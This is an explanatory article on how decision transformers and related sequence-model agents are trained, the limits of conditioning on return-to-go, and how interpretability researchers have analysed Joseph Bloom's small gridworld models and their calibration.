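# Reverse-engineering decision transformers and other agents trained as sequence models

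## How an agent is trained as a sequence model

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, such as the moves in a video game or the motions of a robot. Most reinforcement learning systems learn by trial and error, but a decision transformer learns from recorded behaviour. It is a neural network with the same design as a language model, trained to predict the next action in a record from what has happened so far and how much reward is still to come. Researchers proposed the design in 2021, and some have since tried to work out what these networks compute internally. That work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to turn the numbers inside a trained network into an algorithm a person can follow.

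An agent is a system that acts in an environment. At each step it receives an observation, such as the grid squares in front of it, and picks an action, such as turning left or moving forward. The environment then produces a new observation and a reward, which is a number. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines the agent's task as finding the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. An episode is one run from start to finish. A trajectory is the ordered record of an episode's observations, actions and rewards, and the return is the sum of those rewards.

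Decision transformers come from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of trajectories that other agents or people produced earlier. The agent doesn't learn by trial and error, so it doesn't need an environment where it can fail safely. But learning is harder without trying actions, because the trajectories don't show what would have happened after actions nobody took.

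### From an episode to a row of tokens

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens. In a language model each token is a word or a piece of one. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, built the sequence out of an episode, with three tokens for every time step: the return-to-go, the observation and the action. An episode of T steps becomes

RTG_1, o_1, a_1, RTG_2, o_2, a_2, ..., RTG_T, o_T, a_T

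where o is an observation, a is an action, and the return-to-go (RTG) is the reward still to come:

RTG_t = r_t + r_(t+1) + ... + r_T

The sequence contains the return-to-go instead of the rewards, because Chen and colleagues wanted the model's actions to depend on the reward a user hopes to get in future, which past rewards don't specify. The return-to-go is easy to compute during training because the episode is already over, so a program can add up the rewards that followed each step.

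In an invented episode of three steps, the agent picks up a coin worth 1, crosses an empty square worth nothing, and steps onto a goal worth 2. The fourth column below gives the return-to-go used in the training sequence. The last column is for a run in which a user asked for a return of 5, and the next few paragraphs explain it.

| Step | Action | Reward | RTG in the training record | RTG in a run with target 5 |
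|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pick up coin | 1 | 1 + 0 + 2 = 3 | 5 |
| 2 | move forward | 0 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| 3 | step onto goal | 2 | 2 | 4 − 0 = 4 |

The model is trained to predict the next action. At each observation token, it outputs a probability for every possible action. A causal mask, as in language models, prevents each token from using later ones, so the first prediction in the example depends only on (3, o_1) and the second only on (3, o_1, pick up coin, 2, o_2). The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the recorded action. If those probabilities are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the penalties are 0.69, 0.22 and 0.11, and training adjusts the network's weights to lower their average, here 0.34. For continuous actions, such as the force on a robot's joint, Chen and colleagues used the squared error instead. They also tried training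 the model to predict observations and returns-to-go, but this did not improve performance.

This procedure does not reward good play. An episode in which the agent walks into a wall and earns −1 is as valid a training example as any other, and is labelled −1. The model can learn which actions were taken in a given situation in episodes that went on to earn a given amount.

The association becomes useful when someone runs the agent. The user now chooses the first return-to-go, usually a high one. Chen and colleagues set it near the largest return in the data for the Atari games Breakout and Pong, and at about five times the largest for Qbert and Seaquest. The model outputs an action, the environment produces a reward and a new observation, and a program subtracts the reward from the target before the next step:

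RTG_(t+1) = RTG_t − r_t

In the last column of the table, the user asked for a return of 5 and the same three rewards arrived. The return-to-go was 5, 4, then 4, and the episode ended with 2 remaining. The subtraction doesn't check whether the target was reachable. In many grid tasks the only reward comes at the end, so the return-to-go stays at its starting value for the whole episode.

The model receives only the last K steps, which make 3K tokens. Chen and colleagues used K = 30 for most Atari games and K = 50 for Pong. With K = 1, the Breakout score fell from 267.5 to 73.9 and the Pong score from 106.1 to 2.5, on a scale where 100 is a professional player's score. One explanation they offer is that the records come from many policies, and a longer history lets the model identify which one it is continuing.

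Conditioning on return is known to work poorly when outcomes depend on chance. As Murphy notes, some recorded episodes earned a high return by luck, and the model cannot separate luck from skill. Suppose a hundred recorded agents each bought a lottery ticket and one won 50. A model asked for a return of 50 will then favour buying a ticket, although buying usually loses money.

### How decision transformers differ from other agents

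The most similar method is behaviour cloning, which trains a model to copy recorded actions without a return-to-go input. Murphy describes the decision transformer as behaviour cloning conditioned on the return-to-go. This conditioning matters most when the recorded actions are poor, as Chen and colleagues showed in Key-to-Door, a grid task with three rooms. The agent can pick up a key in the first room, crosses an empty second room, and earns a reward at the door in the third only if it took the key. When both models were trained on 1,000 trajectories of random actions, the decision transformer succeeded in 71.8% of episodes and behaviour cloning in 1.4%, compared with 3.1% for random play.

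Cloning only the successful episodes raised the rate to 69.9%, so on this task asking for a high return had much the same effect as discarding the failures. Chen and colleagues found something similar on eight robot-control datasets, where an expert scores 100. Cloning the best tenth of the data averaged 56.7, close to the decision transformer's score, while cloning all of it averaged 39.5. The two methods' results differed much more on Atari, where the dataset was small. On Breakout, the decision transformer averaged 267.5, with a wide spread over three training runs, while cloning the best tenth reached 28.5. Chen and colleagues suggest that the decision transformer also learns something general from the mediocre episodes that a filter discards.

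A trajectory transformer predicts observations and rewards as well as actions, and it is used with a search procedure to choose what to do. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*, Janner, Li and Levine (2021) trained a transformer on all three quantities, converting each dimension into a discrete token. A body with 17 sensor readings and 6 motors needs 17 + 6 + 1 = 24 tokens per step, including one for reward but not counting the estimate of future reward they add for planning. They choose actions with beam search, a procedure from language processing that extends several candidate futures at once, keeps the few with the highest predicted reward, and repeats. The agent carries out the first action of the best candidate, then searches again from the new observation. Part of the explanation for any action therefore lies in the search program, outside the network.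 A decision transformer computes each action in a single pass through its weights, so a researcher can look for the whole computation there.

Actor-critic agents learn by trial and error. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates the value V of a situation, meaning the future reward the agent can expect from it. After each step the training procedure computes

δ = r_t + γV(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t)

where s is the situation and γ is a discount, at most 1, on later rewards. Suppose the critic's estimate was 2, the action earned 1, and the estimate for the new situation is 1.5. With γ = 1, δ is 0.5: the step went better than predicted, so the procedure makes that action more likely and raises the critic's estimate for the situation it started from. According to Murphy, actor and critic often share one network with two outputs, a vector of action scores and a single number for the value.

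Both designs contain a number that stands for future reward. An actor-critic network computes this number from the observation and outputs it, while a decision transformer takes it as an input set by the user. However, Chen and colleagues also trained a decision transformer variant on Key-to-Door that predicted the return as well as the action, and its return prediction changed with events during the episode.

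### One forward pass

To respond to observation o_t, the agent first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. In a gridworld the observation is a list of numbers, which a learned matrix maps to a vector of, say, 128 entries. For video images, a convolutional network produces the vector instead. The return-to-go is a single number, so its embedding starts out as that number times a learned vector, plus a constant vector. The model also adds a vector for the time step, which is the same for all three tokens of the step. The original design then normalises the embeddings to a common scale.

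From here on, each token position has its own running vector, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) developed the description of transformers that most later work on decision transformers uses. In this description, each layer takes its input from the residual stream through a linear map and adds its output back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer's output remains available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

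A layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions, and they are the only part of the network that does so. Elhage and colleagues split the work of a head into two halves. The QK circuit determines which tokens the head reads. It compares the vector at the current position with the vector at each earlier position and at its own, and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. The OV circuit determines what reading a token writes: it maps the vector at the source to the vector that the head adds at the destination. If A_ij is the weight that position i gives to position j, and x_j is the residual stream at j, the head adds at position i

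the sum over j of A_ij × (W_O W_V x_j)

where W_V and W_O are the two learned matrices of the OV circuit. The QK circuit enters only through the weights A_ij.

An invented case with numbers may help. Suppose a head at the observation token puts a weight of 0.7 on the return-to-go token and 0.3 on the observation token itself. Through the OV circuit, reading the return-to-go would raise the score for moving forward by 2, and reading the observation would lower it by 1. The head's total effect on the score is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.1. If an obstacle appears and the QK circuit now shifts the weights to 0.1 and 0.9, the same two effects give 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7, and the head works against moving forward. (For simplicity the example holds the two OV effects fixed, although a new observation would normally change one of them.)

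The other component is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP layer. At each position separately, it passes the residual stream through a set of nonlinear units called neurons and adds the result back. MLP layers are harder to interpret than attention heads. Elhage and colleagues mostly analyzed toy models with at most two layers and no MLPs, and reported much less success with MLPs. Decision transformers normally have both attention heads and MLP layers, so the framework fully accounts for only part of the network.

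After the last layer, a linear map turns the residual stream at the observation token into one score per action, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. Because the residual stream is a sum and the map is linear, each logit is also a sum, with one term for the embedding, one for each attention head and one for each MLP layer. A researcher can therefore list how much each component contributed directly to the logit for "move forward" in a particular situation, although a normalisation before the map complicates this by rescaling all the terms together.

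The model predicts its action from the observation token, but the return-to-go is one position earlier. Only attention heads move information between positions, so the requested return can affect the action only if some head moves it to the observation token. This constraint recurs in all the circuit work on these agents.

### Tools for opening the network

Interpretability researchers describe their findings in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as the presence of a wall ahead. It is often represented as a direction in the model's activations, which are the intermediate values the network computes. A circuit is a set of connected components that together produce a particular behaviour.

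Ablation is the simplest test of a proposed circuit. The researcher replaces a component's output with zero, or with its average over many inputs, and observes which behaviour disappears. Activation patching is more selective. In the usual procedure, which *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) describes, the researcher runs the model on an input it handles correctly and on a slightly altered input that leads to an error, copies one internal activation from the correct run into the other, and measures how far the logits move back towards the right answer. With a decision transformer, the two runs can share every observation and differ only in the return-to-go. Patching one place at a time can miss effects that two components produce jointly, as *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) proves for several idealised types of connection.

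A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from the model's activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, though the model may not use it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network trained to re-express activations as a few active features out of many. SAEs are useful because a network can store more features than it has dimensions, so single neurons respond to several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats SAE features as candidates that still need a causal test, such as ablation.

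Researchers developed these tools mostly on language and image models, and decision transformers let them try the tools on an agent with little compute. The original Atari models had six layers with eight attention heads each, and the robot-control models had three layers with one head each, compared with 96 layers in the language model GPT-3. Decision transformers are also convenient for experiments because one input number, the return-to-go, is supposed to change how well the agent plays. A researcher can hold the observation fixed, move the return-to-go from 0 to 1, and trace what changes inside the model. This can explain the agent's behaviour only if the behaviour follows the return-to-go, which researchers need to check for each model they study.

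## Choosing a task, training data and a model small enough to read

Most of the detailed circuit work on decision transformers concerns two small models that Joseph Bloom presented in 2023. He trained the first, described in *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, to cross a room with moving obstacles. The second, MemoryDT, appeared later that year in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator* and has to remember an object and walk to a matching one. For each model Bloom chose a task, a source of recorded episodes, a network size and a way of turning the agent's view into numbers. All four choices affect how much of the network a researcher can explain.

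### The task

Tasks with a few discrete actions are the easiest to analyse, because the researcher can compare the logits for two actions. It also helps if the observation consists of separate objects, so that the researcher can change only one object and see which parts of the network respond. The most useful changes reverse the correct action. The task should not be solvable with the same series of moves every time, because the network could then memorise the moves and there would be no algorithm to find.

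Bloom took both tasks from Minigrid, a Python package of small grid environments that the Farama Foundation maintains. The agent can turn left, turn right or move forward one square, and it sees a 7 × 7 block of squares from its own point of view. Each position in the view has a column and a row, numbered from 0 to 6, and the agent always stands at (3, 6), the middle of the bottom row. In both tasks a success earns

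1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit)

No agent can earn a return of exactly 1. With a limit of 100 steps, an agent that succeeds in 20 steps earns 0.82 and one that needs 60 earns 0.46.

In Dynamic Obstacles, the agent must reach a green goal square in a room that is empty except for randomly moving obstacles. According to the Farama Foundation's *Dynamic Obstacles* page, an episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, hits an obstacle and receives −1, or runs out of time and receives 0. Bloom writes that walking into a wall also ends the episode with a reward of −1. The three outcomes have clearly different returns, so a user can ask for three kinds of behaviour.

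The agent needs no memory, because the current view is enough to play well, and the random movement prevents it from memorising a route. But the room never changes, and the goal always has the same colour and sits in a corner, so a network could recognise the goal by its object type, its colour or the walls beside it. Bloom reports that such correlations left him unclear about some details of the model.

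The other task, Memory, requires the agent to use its history. The Farama Foundation's *Memory* page describes an agent that sees an object in a small room, walks down a hallway that splits at the end, and must go to the matching object. In Bloom's version, the agent always starts on the same square, facing the hallway, with the instruction, a key or a ball, immediately to its left. The targets are a key on one side of the split and a ball on the other. The agent earns its reward by stepping onto the square next to the matching target, and gets 0 if it goes to the wrong one or runs out of time. Four of Minigrid's actions, such as dropping an object, don't help in this task.

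The best route is four steps forward, a turn, and one more step forward. In *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, Bloom and Jay Bailey (2023) give 0.892 as the highest possible return, which fits six steps under a limit of 50. From the starting square, the agent sees the instruction at (2, 6) and the targets at (1, 2) and (5, 2). After one step forward, the instruction is behind the agent and out of view, so at the split the agent has to get it from an earlier observation.

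Episodes differ only in which object is the instruction and which target is on which side, so the task has four versions. In the table, A is 1 if the instruction is a ball, and B is 1 if the key target is on the left.

| Instruction | Key target | A | B | Correct turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| key | left | 0 | 1 | left |
| key | right | 0 | 0 | right |
| ball | left | 1 | 1 | right |
| ball | right | 1 | 0 | left |

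The agent should turn left when exactly one of A and B is 1, which is the exclusive or (XOR) function. Changing either fact reverses the correct turn, so every version of the task has two counterfactuals.

XOR also prevents the agent from getting the answer by linear addition alone, even though its first observation contains the instruction and both targets. If a network turned left whenever the score w_A × A + w_B × B + c was positive, the two left-turn rows would require w_B + c > 0 and w_A + c > 0, so w_A + w_B + 2c would have to be positive. The two right-turn rows would require c < 0 and w_A + w_B + c < 0, so the same quantity would have to be negative, and no weights satisfy both conditions.

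The weakness of the Memory task is that it has few situations. A network could in principle memorize four routes, so good play alone is not evidence that it has learned a general rule for matching objects.

### The recorded episodes

Bloom trained both decision transformers on records from agents trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used actor-critic method. For Dynamic Obstacles, he saved episodes from the PPO agent's own training, which earned a range of returns. He would have preferred to sample from PPO agents of deliberately varied quality, but saving the training episodes was much quicker.

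The records need to include failures because the return-to-go is informative only if it varies. If every recorded episode of the Memory task ended in success with a return of 0.89, the model could predict the recorded actions equally well while ignoring the return-to-go, and the data would contain no examples of how to act when a user asks for 0. Training would amount to behaviour cloning with an extra constant input. With failures in the data, the same view of the split appears in some episodes with a correct turn and a return-to-go of 0.89, and in others with a wrong turn and a return-to-go of 0. Using the return-to-go then improves the model's predictions, and researchers can compare the two cases to trace how it affects the turn.

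For MemoryDT, Bloom had to produce the failures deliberately. He first trained a PPO agent, a convolutional network with a recurrent memory, until it reliably solved the task. He then recorded 24,000 episodes, one third of them sampled at temperature 1 and two thirds at temperature 5. Temperature is a number T that divides the logits before the softmax:

p(a) = exp(z_a / T) / the sum over all actions b of exp(z_b / T)

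where z_a is the logit of action a. Suppose the agent gives its favourite action a logit of 5 and the six others 0. At temperature 1 it takes the favourite 96% of the time, and at temperature 5 only 31% of the time. The 16,000 high-temperature episodes therefore contain many mistakes. Some of them also show the agent wandering off its usual route and then recovering, which gives the decision transformer examples of good play from unusual positions.

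The drawback is that failure and randomness occur together in the data. A low return suggests that the episode came from the high-temperature agent, although Bloom points out that this agent sometimes succeeds. When a component of MemoryDT responds to a low return-to-go, it may be helping the model choose the wrong object, or it may be making the model's actions more erratic. Failures from a second agent trained to walk to the wrong object would not have this problem. The high temperature also added many useless actions to the data. The PPO agent already took some useless actions, which Bloom attributes to a training bonus for varied behaviour.

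The Dynamic Obstacles data also had defects. Few episodes earned a low positive return, so the model had little to learn from in that range. The PPO agent seems to have succeeded early by going clockwise around the room, and Bloom thinks this habit probably dominated the recorded episodes and passed to the decision transformer. Early versions of the model also avoided the goal. An episode contains only one step onto the goal square, so Bloom fixed this by sampling the final steps of episodes more often during training.

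### The size of the network

For Dynamic Obstacles, Bloom tried networks with zero, one and two layers, widths of 32, 64 and 128, two and four heads, and contexts of one, three and nine time steps. The network that seemed to perform most robustly had one layer, two heads, a width of 128 and a context of one time step. A network with no layers has no attention heads to carry the return-to-go to the observation token, so a decision transformer needs at least one layer to act on the return-to-go its user sets.

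| | First model | MemoryDT |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Dynamic Obstacles | Memory |
| Layers | 1 | 3 |
| Heads per layer | 2 | 8 |
| Width of residual stream | 128 | 256 |
| Context | 1 time step | 9 time steps |
| Layer normalisation | no | yes |
| Numbers per observation | 147 integers | 980 zeros and ones |
| Possible actions | 3 | 7 |

In a single-layer network, no head can use another head's output, so a researcher can study the two heads separately and then examine what the MLP layer does with their outputs. But MemoryDT has 24 heads in three layers, with 192 pairs in which one head can use the output of another in an earlier layer, and 512 chains of three. Testing a method on a single-layer network can't show whether it works when heads use the outputs of earlier heads.

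With a context of one time step, each head can attend only to the return-to-go and the observation when the model chooses an action. Since the head's two attention weights add up to 1, one number describes how the weight is split. In MemoryDT, by comparison, the latest observation token can attend to 26 tokens. But a model with a context of one step has no access to earlier steps, so it can't solve Memory or other tasks that require remembering them.

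Bloom also removed layer normalisation (LayerNorm), which rescales each vector according to the spread of its entries before it reaches the next component. With LayerNorm, a component that adds 2 to the logit for moving forward may add only 1 if another component doubles the spread, even though its own output is the same. Without LayerNorm, the contributions to each logit add up exactly. The drawback is that ordinary transformers use LayerNorm, and so does MemoryDT, although Bloom wrote that he wished he could have done without it there.

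Bloom also trained the first model long after its loss had stopped falling. He used weight decay, which keeps shrinking the weights, hoping to favour a general solution over a memorised one. He found some evidence that the model played well long before it became interpretable, so he had partly selected it for being readable. He suspects that many models perform well without such tidy internal structure. He considers success on a network this simple only weak evidence that the same methods will work on more complicated decision transformers.

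The published descriptions of MemoryDT are inconsistent about its width. Bloom's first account lists 256 dimensions for the residual stream but 128 for the return-to-go embedding. The model adds this embedding to the residual stream, so the two widths should match. Bloom and Bailey give the observation embedding a length of 256, and Bloom writes in a comment that the model has over a million parameters. At width 256, the attention matrices contain 3 × 4 × 256 × 256 = 786,432 weights and the observation embedding contains 980 × 256 = 250,880, which already makes 1,037,312. The 128 is probably a mistake, perhaps carried over from the first model.

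The sources also disagree about context length. Bloom's first account gives 26 tokens, or nine time steps, and Bailey also says nine, but Bloom says ten in a comment on the later post. Nine is better supported, because nine steps of three tokens make 27, and leaving out the last action, which the model has yet to predict, gives 26. Ten steps would give 29. When an episode is shorter than the context, padding fills the earlier positions with zeros for the observation, a special padding action and a copy of the return-to-go. After four steps forward, the first real observation is in the fifth position, so the published analyses call it S5.

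Bloom's post describes a context of two tokens for the first model, but an example command in the documentation for his code library, also called *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, trains a network of the same shape with three. The third token is the action, which comes after the prediction and can't influence it.

Decision transformers can be much smaller than either of these. *Decision Transformer Pocket*, an undated demonstration project, trains a model with 18,371 parameters on 4,000 corridor episodes of mixed quality. A reward of 0.4 lies nearby, and a larger one requires fetching a key and opening a door. In 300 test episodes for each target, the model always took the small reward when the target was 0.4 and the larger one when it was 1. The project includes no analysis of the model's circuits, but the model's behavior differs clearly between targets, as such an analysis requires.

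### Turning the view into vectors

Minigrid describes each visible square with three whole numbers, which give the object's type, its colour and its state, such as whether a door is open. A 7 × 7 view therefore contains 147 numbers. For the first model, Bloom passed these numbers straight to a learned linear map. This dense encoding treats arbitrary labels as quantities. A wall has object number 2, an obstacle 6 and the goal 8. If v is the vector the model has learned for the object number in the square ahead, a wall there adds 2v to the observation embedding, an obstacle adds 6v and the goal adds 8v. These fixed ratios distorted how the first model avoids walls and obstacles.

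MemoryDT uses a one-hot encoding. Each square has 20 yes-or-no entries, one for every possible object type, colour and state, and the model learns a separate vector for each entry at each position. Bloom and Bailey define the observation embedding as the sum of the vectors for everything present:

O_t = the sum over i, j and c of I_t(i, j, c) × E(i, j, c)

Here i is the column, j is the row and c is the property, such as "key" or "green". I_t(i, j, c) is 1 if that property is present at that position at time t and 0 otherwise, and E(i, j, c) is the learned vector. A green key at (2, 6) contributes E(2, 6, key) + E(2, 6, green), plus a vector for its state. To replace the key with a ball of the same colour, a researcher computes

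O_t − E(2, 6, key) + E(2, 6, ball)

and the rest of the embedding stays the same. This makes precise counterfactuals easy to build. The encoding also has no entry for "the instruction is a key", because the instruction can appear at different positions as the agent moves and turns. If the model represents that idea, it must have learned to do so.

One-hot encoding removes the false arithmetic, but it doesn't give the model any knowledge of space. A key at (2, 6) and a key at (2, 5) start out as unrelated inputs, and the model has to learn from the data that they are both keys. The encoding also identifies objects for the model, which an agent that sees pixels would have to do itself. Bloom and Bailey chose gridworlds partly to avoid training convolutional layers for images, so their results don't show how an agent gets from pixels to objects. Bloom later commented on his first post that he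 had repeated the Dynamic Obstacles work with a cleaner encoding and got mostly similar results that were a little easier to interpret.

### Software

Bloom built his models with TransformerLens, an open-source library for reading and editing a transformer's intermediate values. His own library adds scripts for training PPO agents and decision transformers, and an app that shows the model's activations and action preferences while the user plays a Minigrid game. The user chooses moves with the keyboard and can ignore the model's preferences. This freedom matters most in Memory, where the model follows nearly the same route every time and a researcher has to leave that route to see what else it has learned. The documentation specifies Python 3.9 and Minigrid 2.1, so anyone reusing the code will probably need to update it.

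Newer packages cover parts of the same work. The *Action Bonus* page of the Farama Foundation's Minigrid documentation includes a ready-made wrapper for one-hot observations. EnvPool, a library for running environments, supports the Minigrid tasks and reports the agent's position in the full grid, which could serve as the label for training a linear probe. PyTorch's TorchRL library contains a decision transformer based on GPT-2. It is convenient for training, but GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, so a researcher who wants Bloom's simplifications would have to modify the model.

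The most complete recent toolkit is *DT-Circuits* (2026) by Sadhumitha S., whose original GitHub repository is sadhumitha-s/DT-Circuits. It includes a decision transformer whose activations users can edit, along with tools for activation patching, sparse autoencoders and automated circuit discovery. Users can also switch off heads or connections and watch the altered agent play in Minigrid. The project's description lists the software's features but reports no findings about how a trained model works. Its data collector gathers what the project calls expert trajectories from a PPO agent, so anyone studying the return-to-go should first check that the collected episodes include enough failures.

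## Testing whether behaviour follows the requested return

A decision transformer could predict its training records perfectly and still achieve a much lower return than the user requested, because the actions in high-return episodes may not have caused the high returns. Researchers therefore need to measure how a model responds to the return-to-go before looking for the circuits behind that response.

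### What a perfect predictor would do

Bayes' rule gives the action probabilities of a perfect predictor:

P(a | s, R) = P(a | s) × P(R | s, a) / P(R | s)

Here s is the situation, including any history the model receives, and R is the return-to-go. P(a | s) is how often the demonstrators (the agents or people who produced the records) took action a in that situation. P(R | s, a) is how often the episode then earned R. The denominator is the same for every action. In *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (2022), Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues used this formula to work out when conditioning on return finds the best policy. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same formula and describes it as reweighting the demonstrators' policy towards actions that led to the target return.

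The formula can give bad advice. Suppose one action always pays 0.5, while a gamble pays 1 a tenth of the time and otherwise 0, and the demonstrators chose each equally often. Only the gamble ever pays 1, so for a request of 1

P(gamble) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1

The predictor always gambles and earns 0.1 on average. It would do the same if only one demonstrator in a thousand had gambled.

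| Requested return | Safe action | Gamble | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 0% | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0.1 |

In this example the user gets the best result by requesting 0.5, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues also constructed a case in which no target gives the best result. Suppose, for example, that every return is 0 or 1. The better action returns 1 with probability 0.9 and the worse one with probability 0.1, but the demonstrators took the better action only 10% of the time. When the user requests 1, the two actions get equal weights, 0.1 × 0.9 and 0.9 × 0.1, so the predictor picks each half the time. Its average return is 0.5, while always taking the better action would average 0.9. When the user requests 0, the predictor almost always picks the worse action.

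Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, found the same problem in trained decision transformers. In their gambling task, one action always pays 1 and two others pay random amounts. A perfect predictor asked for 1 would take the safe action two thirds of the time and a gamble that averages −2.5 the rest of the time, for an average of −0.17. The best average their decision transformer reached was −0.02, while a standard method based on value estimates reached 1. They also tested a version of the sliding-tile puzzle 2048 in which the agent earns 1 for making a 128 tile. The decision transformer won at most about 60% of games, and it did no better with 5 million recorded steps than with 5% of them. (They also tested Connect Four, but the paper gives the decision transformer's best average return there as 0.2 in the text and 0.8 in a table.)

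More data can't fix this, because the formula already describes a predictor with unlimited data. Paster and colleagues proved that such a predictor can reliably achieve a requested outcome only if knowing the outcome would not help predict what the environment does next. In the gambling task, knowing that an episode earned 1 reveals that the gamble succeeded. Their method sorts the records into groups that carry no information about luck and replaces each record's return with its group's average. This method won about 80% of the 2048 games.

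Brandfonbrener and colleagues give three conditions under which a perfect predictor earns close to what its user requests. From every starting situation, a share of at least α of the recorded episodes must have earned the requested return. The environment must be nearly deterministic, departing from its usual response with a probability of at most ε per step. Finally, the target must fall by each reward the agent receives, which the subtraction at run time ensures. For episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the average shortfall is then at most

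ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

In a deterministic environment, ε is 0, so the bound is also 0. But it grows quickly with randomness. With ε = 0.001, α = 0.1 and H = 10, the bound is 1.2, where the largest possible return is 10.

Of the two gridworld tasks, Memory avoids the luck problem because its only randomness is in the starting layout, which the theorem allows. In Dynamic Obstacles, the obstacles move at random, so some of the fastest recorded successes may have depended on a path that happened to clear. A model asked for a very high return may take the same risks.

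Coverage can fail even in a deterministic environment. Brandfonbrener and colleagues recorded random walks of a point on a plane, with a reward of 1 inside a central goal region and −1 in a ring around it. A walk that reached the goal usually spent more time in the ring than in the goal, so the data contained few if any positive returns, and the return-conditioned models never learned to achieve one. When they changed the reward to decrease gradually with distance from the goal, the same kind of model performed well.

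### When the return-to-go adds nothing

A model may also ignore the return-to-go because using it would not improve its predictions. In Bayes' formula, this happens when P(R | s, a) is the same for every action the demonstrators take in situation s, which makes P(a | s, R) equal to P(a | s). This could be because the return doesn't depend on the current action, or because the history already determines what the demonstrator will do.

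Suppose half of the records come from an expert who always goes right and earns 1, and half from a novice who always goes left and earns 0. At the first step, a model without the return-to-go can do no better than give each action a probability of 0.5, for a penalty of 0.69. The return-to-go removes this penalty. But from the second step on, the context contains the first action, which already identifies the demonstrator. Over a 30-step episode, using the return-to-go lowers the average penalty by only 0.69 / 30 = 0.023, so training gives the model little reason to use it. If the agent's first move happens to be left, a perfect predictor will probably go on playing like the novice even when the target is 1. (Strictly, the combination never occurs in the records, so they don't determine what the model does.)

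Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer* that the history of observations and actions also makes earlier returns-to-go redundant. Two successive returns-to-go differ by the reward received between them, so a series of them gives the same information as the latest one plus the past rewards. Under the usual assumptions, past rewards add no information about the current situation beyond what past observations and actions provide. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the returns-to-go from the transformer's input and applied only the latest one, just before the action prediction. This shortened the sequence by a third and improved scores on robot-control tasks.

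A test of a standard decision transformer has to change all the returns-to-go in its context together. In the Memory task the values should all be equal, because the agent receives a reward only when the episode ends. A series such as 0.89, 0.89, 0 would mean that the agent had received 0.89 before then.

### Drawing a calibration curve

A researcher draws a calibration curve by choosing a series of target returns, running many episodes at each, and plotting the average return against the target. The points lie on the diagonal if the agent earns the target return, and form a horizontal line if it ignores the target. Paster and colleagues add a histogram of the training returns to the plot, so readers can see which targets were common, rare or absent in training.

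Judged by its average return, an agent that earns 1 in half of its episodes and 0 in the other half looks perfectly calibrated at a target of 0.5. Plotting the individual returns as well reveals the split. Averages over few episodes are also noisy. With 30 episodes per target and a success rate near one half, the standard error of each average is about 0.09, so a difference of less than about 0.25 between the averages at two targets could easily be chance.

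Some targets are impossible to match. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (Pei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines a target as feasible in a given situation if some action has an expected return equal or arbitrarily close to it. In the example with the safe action and the gamble, neither action averages 0.3, so a model that misses a target of 0.3 is not necessarily faulty.

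Another test tracks the return-to-go, which should reach 0 by the end of the episode if the agent earns exactly the requested return. Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, ran this test on a decision transformer that controls a simulated four-legged robot, with 100 episodes per target return. The return-to-go ended well below 0 for every target, so the agent earned much more than requested. They attribute this to the small share of the model's attention that goes to return-to-go tokens.

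A behaviour-cloning model trained on the same records makes a useful control. *Decision Transformer Pocket* includes one in its small corridor project, where the decision transformer always obtained whichever of two rewards the user requested. The cloning model reached the desired reward in 33.3% of episodes for one target and 66.7% for the other. These rates add up to 100%, as they should if the model behaves the same way whichever reward is requested. A larger cloning model couldn't have switched between rewards either, because it wouldn't have received the target as input. The comparison is poor evidence about anything else, because the cloning model has only 595 parameters and the decision transformer has 18,371. A cleaner control would use the same network for both models and feed one of them a constant return-to-go.

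### The obstacle-avoiding model

In *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, Bloom found that his Dynamic Obstacles model has an S-shaped calibration curve. The model is well calibrated at three points: it reliably fails with a target of −1, usually survives until time runs out with a target of 0, and reliably reaches the goal with high targets. It is badly calibrated between these points.

Targets between −1 and 0 never occurred in training, because no episode can earn such a return. The curve in that range only shows how the network interpolates, and Bloom does not count it against the model.

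Low positive targets are a harder case, because the agent could achieve them. When the user requests a return of about 0.3, the agent earns about 0.8. Under Minigrid's reward formula, 0.3 means reaching the goal after 78% of the allowed steps and 0.8 means after 22%, so the agent arrives much too early. Bloom suggested that the random obstacles make it hard to arrive after an exact number of steps. A commenter objected that this randomness should average out over many episodes. Bloom agreed that it might with unlimited data, but added that few training episodes had low positive returns and that the penalty for arriving at the wrong time is probably small compared with the penalty for confusing success with failure.

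Bloom then described what the agent does at each of the three calibrated targets.

| Behaviour | RTG −1 | RTG 0 | RTG 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids walls | yes | yes | yes |
| Avoids obstacles | no | yes | yes |
| Avoids the goal | yes | yes | no |

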